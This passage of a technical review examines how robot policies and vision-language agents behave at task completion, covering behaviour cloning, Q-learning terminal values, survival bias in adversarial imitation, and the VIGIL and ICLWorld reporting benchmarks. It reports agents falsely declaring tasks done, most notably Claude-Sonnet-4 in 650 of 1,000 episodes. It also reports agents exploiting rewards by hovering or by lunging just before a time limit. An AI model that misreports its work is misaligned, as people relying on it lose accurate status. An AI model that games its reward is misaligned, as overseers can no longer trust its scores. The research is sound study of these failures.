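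### An arm that kept postponing its release

A robot can also cause trouble by stopping in the right place and staying there. In *VREgo*, Yu (2026) trained policies for a simulated arm from recordings of a person's hand, made with a virtual-reality headset or camera glasses. In one task, the arm had to put a cube on a tray. The test checked whether the cube was resting on the tray when the run ended, but not whether the gripper had released it.

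With 40 demonstrations from the headset, the policy put the cube on the tray in 67 of 100 test layouts but opened the gripper in only nine of those 67. With 40 demonstrations from the glasses, it succeeded in 73 and opened the gripper in 24. The person in the recordings always let go of the cube, so the policies had evidently not learned this last step well. The score didn't reflect this because a trial counted as a success even if the arm held the cube on the tray until time ran out.

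The omission became visible in a harder task, where the arm had to put a block on the tray and then set the cube on top of the block. It could not begin the second move without letting go of the block. It placed the block in 94 of 100 layouts but completed both moves in only two. In 49 of the 94 runs, the gripper never opened after the block was on the tray. In another 22, it opened but never closed again. In one of the two successes, the gripper was still holding the cube when the run ended, and the cube tipped off when the simulator opened the gripper to clean up.

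Yu looked for the cause by examining all 155 predictions that the policy made in one run. Each prediction covers the next 50 steps, of which the arm executes eight before the policy predicts again. In 144 of the 155 predictions with the gripper closed, the plan contained a release, always at step 48. After eight steps, the release should have been 40 steps away. But the hand had not moved, so the policy received the same observation and produced the same plan, and the arm never reached the release.

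The delay comes from the demonstrations, in which the person typically kept the hand still for about a second after setting an object down before spreading the fingers. A policy whose inputs cover only the present moment can't determine how much of that second has passed. Yu also altered the inputs to see what the prediction depended on. Changing the gripper input from closed to open reversed the first predicted grasp command in 146 of 155 cases, while blanking the camera image had no effect on it. The policy was in effect copying the gripper's current state, much like Wen and colleagues' driver who never leaves the red light. It also used the same random noise for every prediction, so variation in the noise couldn't break the loop.

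This explanation rests on one closely examined run, but the results of the fix support it. Yu cut most of the motionless frames from the recordings, changed the hand's path so that it came down on objects from above, and retrained the policy. The arm then held the block to the end in an average of 5.5 runs per 100, down from 49. The number fell to zero with a further rule that made the arm complete any planned release before predicting again.

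With both changes, the arm could let go but still completed the two moves in only about 25 of 100 layouts. Yu also found that in replays of the demonstrations, the open gripper often knocked the cube aside before closing on it. Additional rules for grasping and placing raised the result to 93.8. Yu acknowledges that this figure is optimistic, because the rules relied on object positions from the simulator and Yu developed them on the same 100 layouts.

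In the first task, the cube was already on the tray, so the closed gripper is an example of what the robot did after finishing. In the second, the same habit stopped the robot halfway through the task.

Chen and colleagues audited the endings of the stove-and-pot demonstrations and found that they were mixed. They suspect that mixed endings encourage this kind of incomplete finish, because a policy may learn to reach the goal area without learning to leave the object there cleanly. They recommend that demonstrators record the release, the arm's withdrawal and a period of settling, but have not yet tested this.

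Yu's results suggest being careful about where a recording includes stillness. Staying still is the right behavior to copy at the very end, after the arm has withdrawn. But if the arm pauses before another movement, a policy without memory gets the same observation with two correct responses, waiting and moving. In a task with several stages, a settling period after each stage could therefore cause more of the stalls that Yu had to remove.

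### Missing the end of a stage

Real robots can also have trouble moving from one stage of a task to the next. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an arm fetch an object from a tight cluster. The arm had to push the neighbouring objects aside to make room for its gripper, then grasp the object and place it in a container. The VLA π0.5 sometimes kept pushing when the object was fully exposed and ready to grasp. Their own policy did this less, but it occasionally grasped the object and then resumed pushing with the object in its grip, instead of carrying it to the container. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a remaining weakness in detecting when a sub-task has ended.

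They describe these as typical failures but don't count how often the arm pushed after a grasp, so the observation is weaker evidence than the block-sorting runs. It also concerns the end of a stage, not the whole task. In some respects that should be easier to handle, because the demonstrations show what comes after a grasp. The block-sorting robot had no examples to follow once its blocks were in order.

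Policies can also make the opposite error and stop before the task is done. When another object was already in the container at the start, π0.5 often did not move at all, which Xu and colleagues think was because it treated the task as complete. Yu trained policies to signal the end of the task, using the last second of each recording as examples. Three of them were trained on the same recordings from the glasses and differed only in their random seed. Two put the cube on the tray in 73 and 78 of 100 layouts, while the third signalled that it had finished at the first step of every run and never moved the arm.

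## A lander that hovers over its landing pad

Behaviour cloning leaves the time after completion out of its training objective. Reinforcement learning represents that time by a single number, the value of an episode that has ended, which is usually zero. The agent therefore gets no practice in what to do after success. The value can also affect what the agent does beforehand, because if the agent expects more reward from continuing than from finishing, it has a reason not to finish.

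### What Q-learning stores about the end

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. Suppose a step earns reward r and leads to state s′. The method then moves Q(s, a) towards a target y:

- y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) if the episode continues, with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in s′
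- y = r if the episode terminates

The first rule uses one estimate to improve another, which is called *bootstrapping*. The second rule is the same formula with the value of s′ set to zero.

Suppose the car from the worked example can move by −1, 0 or +1, earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 10, and ends its episode there. With γ = 0.99, Q(9, +1) settles at 1, Q(8, +1) at 0.99 and Q(0, +1) at about 0.91. The estimates for position 10 never change, because updating them requires a step that starts at 10, and every episode ends on arrival. In a table that starts at zero, the three actions at 10 therefore keep equal values of zero. A neural network would extrapolate from positions 8 and 9, where +1 is the best action, so this car could easily drive past its destination, as the cloned car did.

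Whether an agent seeks or avoids an outcome worth zero depends on the value of its alternatives. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) examines a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward and no penalty. After 200,000 training steps, the estimated value of stepping into lava was −0.007, compared with 0.760 for the best action in the same state. The agent had learned to avoid lava because staying alive had a positive value. If that value had been negative, the agent would have preferred to step into the lava.

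### True ends and time limits

Many training episodes end only because a timer runs out. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases that programmers often treat alike. If the task has a real deadline, the timeout is a true end, so the target is r and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the timer only restarts training from varied states, the agent should bootstrap from the last state as though the episode had continued.

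One example from Pardo and colleagues is a game with a deadline. The agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it then cannot leave B and gets a reward of -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. They found similar behavior in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When they gave it episodes of 300 steps and told it the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but nothing after step 300 affected its reward.

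Short episodes don't have to produce bad behaviour afterwards. With bootstrapping at the time limit, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found clear improvements from this bootstrapping, and noted that researchers often don't document it.

This remedy doesn't directly apply to episodes that end on success. Hopper's posture at step 200 resembles its postures at steps 50 and 150, from which training did continue, so the estimate used for bootstrapping is based on data. But a shelf with the cup on it appears only at the end of an episode, so bootstrapping from that state would use an estimate that no experience has corrected. To correct it, engineers would have to let episodes continue after the agent succeeds.

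### How a learned reward can discourage landing

In *adversarial imitation learning*, the reward is learned from demonstrations instead of written by a programmer. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the agent. A higher D gives the agent more reward, and the discriminator and agent train in alternation. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. At D = 0.5 they give about +0.69 and −0.69.

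Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that both formulas can bias an agent when the value after the end of an episode is set to zero. Suppose a lander earns +0.5 on every step, whatever it does, and γ = 0.99. Hovering forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, while a landing that ends the episode on the next step is worth 0.5, so the lander does best to keep hovering. This is called *survival bias*. If the reward is −0.5 per step, hovering is worth −50 and ending the episode is worth −0.5, so the lander does best to end it quickly, even by crashing, which is called *termination bias*.

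A perfect discriminator would not remove survival bias. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine one that pays R for the demonstrator's action and nothing for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and earn R. It can also step away for nothing, step back for R, and repeat, which earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

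The loop is worth more than finishing when γ exceeds 0.618, and nearly 50R when γ = 0.99. The hypothetical car looped because its policy had learned nothing about its destination, whereas this agent would loop because its training objective rewards looping.

Rewards written by hand can have the same effect. The reward in Hopper includes a bonus for staying upright. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents without discounting and without access to the remaining time, some learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

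### Giving the time after the end a learned value

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair uses an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. Researchers had long used such states as a notational device with a reward of zero. In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the discriminator assigns the absorbing state a reward of its own, r(s_a). The return from the last real step T is then

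R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(s_a) / (1 − γ).

If the last step gives a reward of 0.5 and the absorbing state gives 0.6 per step, landing is worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.6 / 0.01 = 59.9, compared with 50 for hovering. Landing is worth more only if the absorbing state's reward per step is above 0.5, the reward for hovering.

The reward can rise above that point because the absorbing state appears in demonstrations that end in a landing but not in the episodes of a hovering agent. The discriminator therefore learns to associate the absorbing state with the demonstrator and assigns it a high reward.

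In the final algorithm, Kostrikov and colleagues added steps from the absorbing state to itself to the training data and let the agent's value network learn R_T through ordinary updates, instead of computing it with the formula. They report that using the formula was "much less stable" but do not explain why. A likely reason is that the formula multiplies r(s_a) by 99. The discriminator keeps changing during training, and if r(s_a) fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the computed value of landing would immediately fall by 9.9. A learned value would fall more gradually.

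They tested the repair on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no special treatment of the end of the episode, the arm did not learn at all from 600 human demonstrations. With the learned absorbing state, it learned quickly. The score measured task completion, so these results don't show whether the arm would have stayed at the goal.

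There is little reason to expect that it would. The absorbing state is an input with one marker set to 1 and every other entry set to 0, and all actions there have the same effect. This state gives the agent a reason to finish the task, but no practice at choosing actions when it observes a finished task.

The repair also works poorly when an episode can end in several ways, because success and failure lead to the same absorbing state. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. Their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded in 26% of runs, about as often as a random choice of door. GAIL succeeded in 97% of runs with the reward formula log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

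### The lander

In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) tested these biases in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. A person provided ten demonstrations. In the standard game, an episode ends with a crash, a flight out of view or a landing. In a second version, only a landing ends it. In a third, only the time limit does, so the agent has to learn from the demonstrations to stay still after touching down.

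The third version is especially relevant because both training and testing include time after the task is complete, and the demonstrations include steps in which the craft sits on the ground with its engines off.

The paper's method, SAIL, multiplies GAIL's reward by a second score, which measures how closely a step resembles the demonstrations. An earlier method, RED, uses the second score alone. The suffix "-b" marks versions whose adversarial reward stays between 0 and 1. The table gives average game points over 50 test runs. The agents did not receive these points as a reward during training.

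| Method | Standard game | Only landing ends the episode | Only the time limit ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 254 | – | 254 |
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | – | 100 |
| RED | 14 | – | −39 |
| GAIL | 258 | −7 | 170 or −69 |
| GAIL-b | 251 | 4 | −69 or 170 |
| SAIL | 257 | 261 | 238 |
| SAIL-b | 263 | 252 | 257 |
| GAIL with absorbing state | 271 | 110 | – |
| GAIL-b with absorbing state | 270 | 186 | – |
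| SAIL with absorbing state | 275 | 255 | – |
| SAIL-b with absorbing state | 270 | 258 | – |

Two cells give alternatives because the main text and the appendix disagree about which version of GAIL scored 170 and which scored −69. The main text gives GAIL 170 and says it lands from some starting conditions and hovers at the goal from others, which fits a score of 170 better than −69.

The second version of the game matches the arithmetic above most closely, since landing is the only way to stop the positive rewards. Both versions of GAIL did very badly there, and the absorbing state recovered a good part of the loss. The standard game is harder to explain, because landing ends the episode there too, yet GAIL landed about as well as the person. Wang and colleagues point out that avoiding an early end also means avoiding a crash, which helps the agent learn to fly. GAIL's reward also isn't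 constant, because it falls for steps that the agent takes more often than the demonstrator. The calculation with +0.5 per step therefore gives the direction of the bias but can't predict every result.

Wang and colleagues also attribute the hovering in the third version to survival bias. But landing no longer ends the episode in that version, so the zero value given to the end of an episode cannot be the direct cause. A craft on the ground keeps earning reward, just as a hovering one does, so the agent's choice depends on the difference in reward per step. If resting earned 0.6 per step and hovering 0.5, then with a discount factor of 0.99, resting forever would be worth 60 and hovering forever 50. If resting earned only 0.51, its advantage would shrink from 10 to 1, which noise in training could easily hide.

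The learned rewards support this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the average learned reward for each possible action at moments in the demonstrations when the craft was on the ground with its engines off. GAIL, RED and SAIL-b all gave the highest reward to doing nothing, by a large margin in SAIL-b and a much smaller one in GAIL and RED. Even so, every adversarial method they tested, including SAIL, switched between partial hovering and landing during training. They conclude that SAIL only partly solves the problem, probably because its reward is never negative.

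A hovering lander has not completed its task. But to land, and to stay down afterward, it would have had to learn that doing nothing on the ground is better than any other action.

### How a benchmark can reward the bias

*DERAIL* (2020), by Freire, Gleave and colleagues, is a set of small diagnostic tasks. (It is unrelated to the similarly named 2026 work on robots told to remain still.) Two of the tasks isolate the effect of termination, using only three states. The first state leads to the second, from which the agent can go back to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts ten steps. In one task every state is worth +1, so the agent should go back and forth between the first two states until time runs out. In the other every state is worth −1, so the agent should end the episode as soon as it can.

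Freire and colleagues trained three public implementations of GAIL on demonstrations from an optimal policy. Two of them matched the demonstrator in the positive version and did worse than random in the negative one. The third failed in the positive version and matched the demonstrator in the negative one. An engineer who tested on only one version could have given a biased implementation a perfect score.

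Larger benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Several popular walking tasks end the episode when the robot falls, so rewarding survival also rewards balance. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator's output with a constant 0.5, which gives the same positive reward at every step, and used no demonstrations. On Hopper, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning.

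In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks. On Hopper, the positive formula reached a normalised score of 1.01, while the negative formula and the one that can take either sign both scored about zero. On HalfCheetah, where only the time limit ends an episode, all three scored about 1.10. Wang concludes that the positive formula works well in typical tasks and that the supposedly unbiased formula, which can take either sign, suits only particular kinds. The results also suggest that typical tasks favour survival. By contrast, in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, where the agent has to complete a task, the positive formula succeeded in at most 3% of runs on any task, while the formula that can take either sign succeeded in at least 91%.

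Kostrikov and colleagues suggest that the latter reward does badly on walking tasks because the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the demonstrator early in training. The reward is then mostly negative, so the agent learns to end its episodes early.

### Robot models trained by reinforcement

Recent work on VLAs often avoids these biases by rewarding each run only once. In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a run ends either on success, with a reward of 1, or at a time limit, with a reward of 0. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) also gives a single reward of 1 for a run that completes its task. Hovering earns nothing under these rules, which improves on the lander's reward. But as with the cup robot, the reward doesn't depend on what the robot would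 have done next.

*π∗0.6* (2025) uses a reward of −1 for each step, 0 for the last step of a successful run, and a large penalty for the last step of a failed one. The value of a state on the way to success is then minus the number of steps left. A negative reward per step normally creates termination bias, and the penalty for failure counteracts it. If success is 300 steps away, a failure penalty of 100 would make failing at once better than continuing, so the penalty has to be larger than the total penalty for the remaining steps. At success the value reaches zero, its maximum, and the method has no target for what happens afterward.

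The older problem can return when researchers use learned rewards again. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved the VLA π0.5 with a reward derived from a cloned policy. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states. This encourages the robot to stay near the demonstrations and to return to them, which is useful until staying there yields more reward than finishing the task. In the six simulated tasks, success leads to an absorbing state, and the method succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of them.

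Even adding a constant to the reward at each step can create a bias. Many algorithms give a small bonus for random choices to keep the agent exploring. With a finite list of actions, this bonus is never negative, so it rewards the agent for surviving. A common alternative penalises the distance from a uniformly random policy. The two differ only by a constant per step, which makes no difference if episodes never end. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the sum stops at an absorbing state, the constant penalises the agent for each step it survives.

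Unlike these methods, *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what a VLA does after success, mostly with policies trained by imitation. Each model received five demonstrations per task on LIBERO, and the paper measured success in two ways. In one test, the simulator signalled success and the run stopped. In the other, the models received no such signal, and success counted only at the step limit.

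| Model | Simulator signals success (%) | Success at the step limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 61.1 | 54.9 |
| π0 with FAST | 55.0 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA | 60.7 | 50.55 |
| UniVLA | 74.75 | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 74.85 | 63.05 |
| OpenVLA-OFT after reinforcement learning, with its own stop detector | 79.6 | 74.9 |

The five imitation-trained models lost between 6 and 16 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessary movements that disturb the objects. In one example, the robot put a wine bottle on a cabinet but kept moving, and the run ended in failure. This is direct evidence that robots undo completed work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On one group of tasks, π0 scored slightly higher at the step limit, which would be impossible if both scores came from the same runs, so some of each gap may be chance. Models trained on more than five demonstrations might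 also lose less.

The last row doesn't show that the robot learned to stay at the goal through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning episodes also ended when a detector signaled that the task was complete, and the same detector stopped the robot in the test. In a separate check, about 13% of the detector's "complete" signals were wrong, so it can stop a robot too soon. Xiao and colleagues did not report how the retrained policy behaves without the detector.

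An agent learns to stay at a goal only if training continues after it arrives. Another task in *DERAIL* does this on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner and earns a reward for every step it spends at the centre. Reaching the centre takes four moves, but the episode continues until step 15, so most of each demonstration shows the agent staying there. Behaviour cloning achieved nearly the best possible score, even though every observation included 20 irrelevant random numbers.

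The same change would make stopping at position 10 the car's best action. Suppose its episodes continue after it arrives and it earns 1 for every step that ends at position 10. With γ = 0.99, staying there is worth 100, while driving on to 11 and coming back to stay is worth 99. Training would now update the estimates for position 10. But the margin is only 1%, so a network that estimates these values roughly might still rate driving on above staying.

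## Household agents that finish a task and do not say so

Neither the block-sorting robot nor the lander could declare its task finished. A language model that controls a household robot can have an action that ends the episode and reports the result. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VIGIL to test how reliably 20 models use such an action. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, met the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes but never reported anything in 201 of those 399.

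### Two scores for each episode

The episodes take place in simulated houses. At each step, the agent receives one image from its own camera, the instruction, and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by giving a point in the image, or report. A report ends the episode and contains a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a brief reason. The agent isn't told whether an action has worked or whether it has reached the goal, because it could then report correctly by repeating what it was told. If the agent doesn't report, the episode ends when it reaches a step limit, between 5 and 40 depending on the task, or makes too many invalid actions.

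The tasks come in eight kinds, with 125 episodes of each. Four kinds each test a single ability: pointing at a visible object, approaching one, finding one that is out of view, or reading an object's state (for example, whether a microwave is open). The other four combine abilities, as when the agent has to walk up to a refrigerator and open it.

Each episode gets two scores:

- W = 1 if the world is in the required state when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise
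- B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ended the episode with a report that matches this state, and 0 otherwise

For most tasks, the matching report is "success". For state-reading tasks, the matching report is the correct label, and W requires only that the object's state be visible. Averaged over all episodes, W − B is the share of them in which the world was in the required state but the agent did not correctly report it.

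Chen and colleagues distinguish false reports, which contradict the actual state, from episodes that run out of steps without a report and episodes that end after too many invalid actions. They use "drift" for episodes that run out of steps with the goal met but unreported, which is a broader meaning than the slow creep of the cup robot's arm. Because W depends on the final state, an agent that reached its goal and then undid it would usually get W = 0, the same as an agent that never reached it. VIGIL therefore can't measure how often agents undo their own work.

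### Equal completion, unequal reporting

InternVL and the commercial model Doubao-Seed-1.8 left the world in the required state almost equally often, but Doubao's B was 37.1% and InternVL's was 17.4%. The table compares them with four other models.

| Model | W (%) | B (%) | Goal met, no report | Mean delay of correct reports (steps) | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 4 of 577 | 1.0 | 225 |
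| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 17 of 404 | 1.2 | 353 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 4 of 292 | 0.9 | 302 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 15 of 252 | 1.9 | 650 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 166 of 392 | 1.9 | 153 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 201 of 399 | 1.4 | 49 |

Agents that reported correctly did so almost at once, with average delays of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after completion across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely. These averages exclude episodes without a report, including 201 from InternVL. Across all of InternVL's completed episodes, most actions after completion were navigation commands and only a few were reports, whereas Gemini's most common action was the report. Part of this difference arises because a report ends the episode, so an agent that reports promptly has few other actions to count.

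InternVL's largest gap between completing a task and correctly reporting it was on the simplest kind, pointing at an object. It pointed at the right object in 99 of 125 episodes but then gave a correct report in only 20. The other 79 make up about a third of the 225 episodes in which it earned W but not B. Approaching an object accounts for another 49. The gap almost disappears on the hardest tasks, but only because InternVL seldom completed them. For example, it met the goal in two of 125 episodes when an obstacle stood in the way.

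The step limits were too short to show whether InternVL would eventually have reported that it had finished or gone on to disturb what it had done.

### Success reported too soon

Claude-Sonnet-4, a model from 2025, had the opposite problem, falsely reporting success in 650 of the 1,000 episodes. It submitted a report in 94% of the episodes where the goal was met and 92% of those where it was not, so its reports were almost useless for telling whether it had finished. InternVL submitted a report in 50% of the episodes where it met the goal and 14% of those where it did not. It reported far too rarely, but its reports were at least a sign that the goal had been met.

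The difference between W and B can hide how uninformative an agent's reports are. It was only 4.1 percentage points for Claude-Sonnet-4, against 22.5 for InternVL, even though Claude's reports were much less informative. The difference can be small because an agent rarely completes the task, and so has few completions to leave unreported, or because it reports nearly all of them.

Few of the false success reports were near misses. The simulator tracked progress towards each goal, for example by measuring the distance to the target. In the ten closely studied models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. False reports were rare or absent once the agent was more than three quarters of the way to the goal. The agents may have misread the scene, or they may have used "success" as a default way to end an episode. Chen and colleagues point out that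 they can't tell which from their data.

They also calculated what would happen if every episode ended with a report of "success", whatever the agent had done. InternVL's B would rise from 17.4% to 29.1%. Qwen3-VL-32B would also gain, but the other eight models would lose, mainly because "success" is never the right answer in a state-reading task. InternVL would correctly report 291 completions, but it would also report success in 584 episodes where the goal was not met. B counts a false report and a missing one equally, though a false report could be much worse for someone who relies on the robot to turn off a stove.

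### What feedback about obstacles changed

An agent might fail to report that it has finished a task because it wastes steps on blocked paths and objects out of reach. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action, neither of which contained information about the goal. One showed whether the agent had tried to use an object that was too far away, and the other showed whether something had blocked its movement.

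| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes that ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

All changes are in percentage points. Gemini and Doubao completed more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional completions. Claude-Sonnet-4 made far fewer false reports but seldom replaced them with correct ones. Its average episode length rose from 6.8 to 10.8 steps, and more of its episodes ended without any report.

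InternVL hardly changed, although its blocked movements fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode. So it can't be true both that these two obstacles explain every reporting failure and that removing some of them is enough to fix it. The result is weaker evidence about InternVL itself, because 7.4 blocked movements per episode is still about three times as many as for any other model in the test. The pointing tasks provide stronger evidence about InternVL. The object is in view and within reach from the start, so the agent doesn't need to move, yet InternVL still left most of its correct answers unreported.

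### What the agent sees and how it has to answer

The lack of recordings after success was a good first explanation for the cloned policies in earlier sections, but it is a weaker one here. Most of the models in VIGIL are general-purpose vision-language models, and Chen and colleagues did not train them on demonstrations that stop at success. The models also had written instructions describing the report action. Gaps in training may still contribute, but problems with perception or the report format could cause the same failures.

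In one state-reading episode, which involved no physical task, Gemini and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that a microwave was closed, while Doubao, given the same view, reported that it was open. An agent that misperceives a door in this way can also fail to notice that it has just closed one.

In other tasks, the agent can learn little from the image about whether it has finished. Pointing at an object doesn't change the scene, so the view is the same before and after a correct answer. Only the text record shows that the agent has already answered. In the approach tasks, the agent must come within 1.5 metres of an object and judge that distance from a single image. It can't compare that image with earlier ones because the record contains no pictures. Yu's robot arm had a related problem. It kept postponing its release because an unchanged observation kept producing the same plan.

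Requiring an answer can cause a failure. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model adapted for robotics, had the object's state in view at the end of 94.4% of its state-reading episodes but scored zero on B because it answered only "success" or "fail", never "open", "closed", "on" or "off". It may have perceived the states correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a mandatory report could bring out failures that a plain stop button would not.

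They also checked whether their instructions had made the agents too cautious. The standard instructions include two warnings against reporting success based on appearances. Without these warnings, InternVL ran out of steps in 68.2% of episodes, compared with 66.1% with them. B changed by less than five percentage points for each of the 20 model configurations tested. But a small change of wording can matter a good deal for particular tasks. Qwen3-VL-4B's B on state-reading tasks fell from 47.2% to 20.0%.

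Another comparison suggests that models in the same family can differ in how often they fail to report a finished task. Qwen3-VL-32B left 42% of its completed episodes unreported, while a variant that reasons at length before answering left 7% unreported but completed fewer tasks. The experiment doesn't show which difference between the two models caused this gap.

### Later results and newer models

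An overlapping team tried to improve such agents by training them on skills that robots use repeatedly, including judging an object's state and a task's progress. *Capek 0.5* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model reached a W of 38.6% and a B of 32.2% on VIGIL, compared with 37.4% and 28.8% for the starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. B rose by more than W, so part of the gain came from better reporting. B rose most in pointing tasks, from 52.8% to 72.8%, but fell from 85.6% to 84.8% in state-reading tasks, even though the training had targeted this skill. The starting model had scored only 29.9% and 20.6% in the original VIGIL paper, which suggests that the test setup has a large effect and that scores from the two papers are not comparable.

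Newer models make up most of the evidence from autumn 2026, but it comes from other benchmarks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, gave six models 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The agents used a control panel with camera views, feedback on blocked motions, and buttons marked "Done" and "Give up". Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 27% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 26%. Their failed runs ended quite differently:

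| Model | Declared the task done (%) | Gave up (%) | Ran out of steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 50 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26 | 73 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 76 | 0 |

If these shares apply to the main experiment, Opus 5.5 falsely declared the task done in about 41 of every 100 runs and succeeded in 27. Astra did so in about 18 and succeeded in 26. Liu and colleagues conclude that Opus more often misjudges the final camera views, while Astra usually recognises that it has fallen short. As in VIGIL, an agent might also press "Done" out of habit to end a run.

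The step limit ended very few of these runs, but the table covers only failed runs, so this doesn't show that newer models have stopped drifting after success. If an agent completed its task and then kept moving harmlessly until the step limit, ICLWorld would count the run as a success because the final state would be correct.

Agents in RobotWorld, a benchmark of 84 simulated robot tasks, sometimes conclude that they have finished when they have not. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an episode in which Kimi K3, which had to sweep blocks, declared the task complete at step 861. The blocks were not in the right place, and the episode continued to its limit of 1,000 steps. Kimi spent the remaining 139 steps on 69 commands that only raised or lowered an empty arm. In another episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to drive to a stove and concluded that it had arrived. It moved again when prompted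 to continue, but soon decided that no further motion was necessary and commanded zero speed for the last 105 steps, although it had not met the goal.

Holding still would have been sensible if the agents had been right, but they were wrong, so it used up time they could have spent correcting the result. These are single episodes, and Yang and colleagues don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs. RobotWorld also shows little about what follows a real success, because success can end an episode at once. For example, when Opus 5.5 allotted 15 steps to releasing a mug, the task succeeded after the first step and the other 14 never ran.

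### Trained completion detectors

A VIGIL agent uses the same model to carry out the task, notice that it has finished and choose to report. Engineers can instead train a separate detector whose signal stops the robot. *SEES* (2026) does this for simulated kitchen tasks. A planner divides each long task into subtasks, and a VLA carries them out one at a time. A small additional network, the *termination head*, uses the VLA's internal features to estimate the probability that the current subtask is complete. If the estimate is at least 0.95 for three consecutive steps, the robot discards the rest of its planned action chunk and starts the next subtask.

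The completion-detection head learns from recordings while the rest of the VLA stays fixed. Its target rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 32 frames, centred on the frame where the subtask ends. A recording of a single subtask stops at that frame, so it appears to include only the first half of the rise. Examples with targets near 1 would then have to come from recordings of longer tasks, which continue into the next subtask.

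The test of the head used 100 runs of two kitchen tasks, with 243 subtask attempts in total. After each completed subtask, the robot continued in additional simulations, so the test could also catch late signals. For comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B, which had often failed to report completion in VIGIL, judged from the camera images after every action chunk whether the subtask was complete.

| Measure | Termination head | Qwen3-VL-32B |
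|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts declared successful | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Average timing error | 10.8 steps | 112.6 steps |
| Runs in which it correctly identified the first failed subtask, or that none had failed | 92.0% | 45.0% |

The timing error is the number of steps between the detector's first signal and the simulator's record of success, whether the signal came early or late. If a detector never signalled, the calculation used the end of the allowed time instead, so missed completions probably account for much of Qwen's timing error of 112.6 steps. The 3.3% is a share of failed attempts, while the 13% error rate of Xiao and colleagues' detector is a share of "complete" signals, so the two rates aren't comparable.

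During this test, the simulator decided when to move on to the next subtask, so the results show that the head recognises completion well, but not that it helps a robot finish more tasks. In a separate experiment, *SEES* let the head control the switch between subtasks. Before further training, success on familiar multi-stage tasks fell from 10.2% to 9.5% with one VLA and from 20.4% to 17.6% with another. The head may not have caused the drop, because the system also replaced one continuous instruction with a series of separate ones, many of which matched none of the single-subtask recordings. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on the weakest subtasks, both VLAs did slightly better than they had without the system, at 13.1% and 21.8%.

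## Steering a robot back to states its teacher visited

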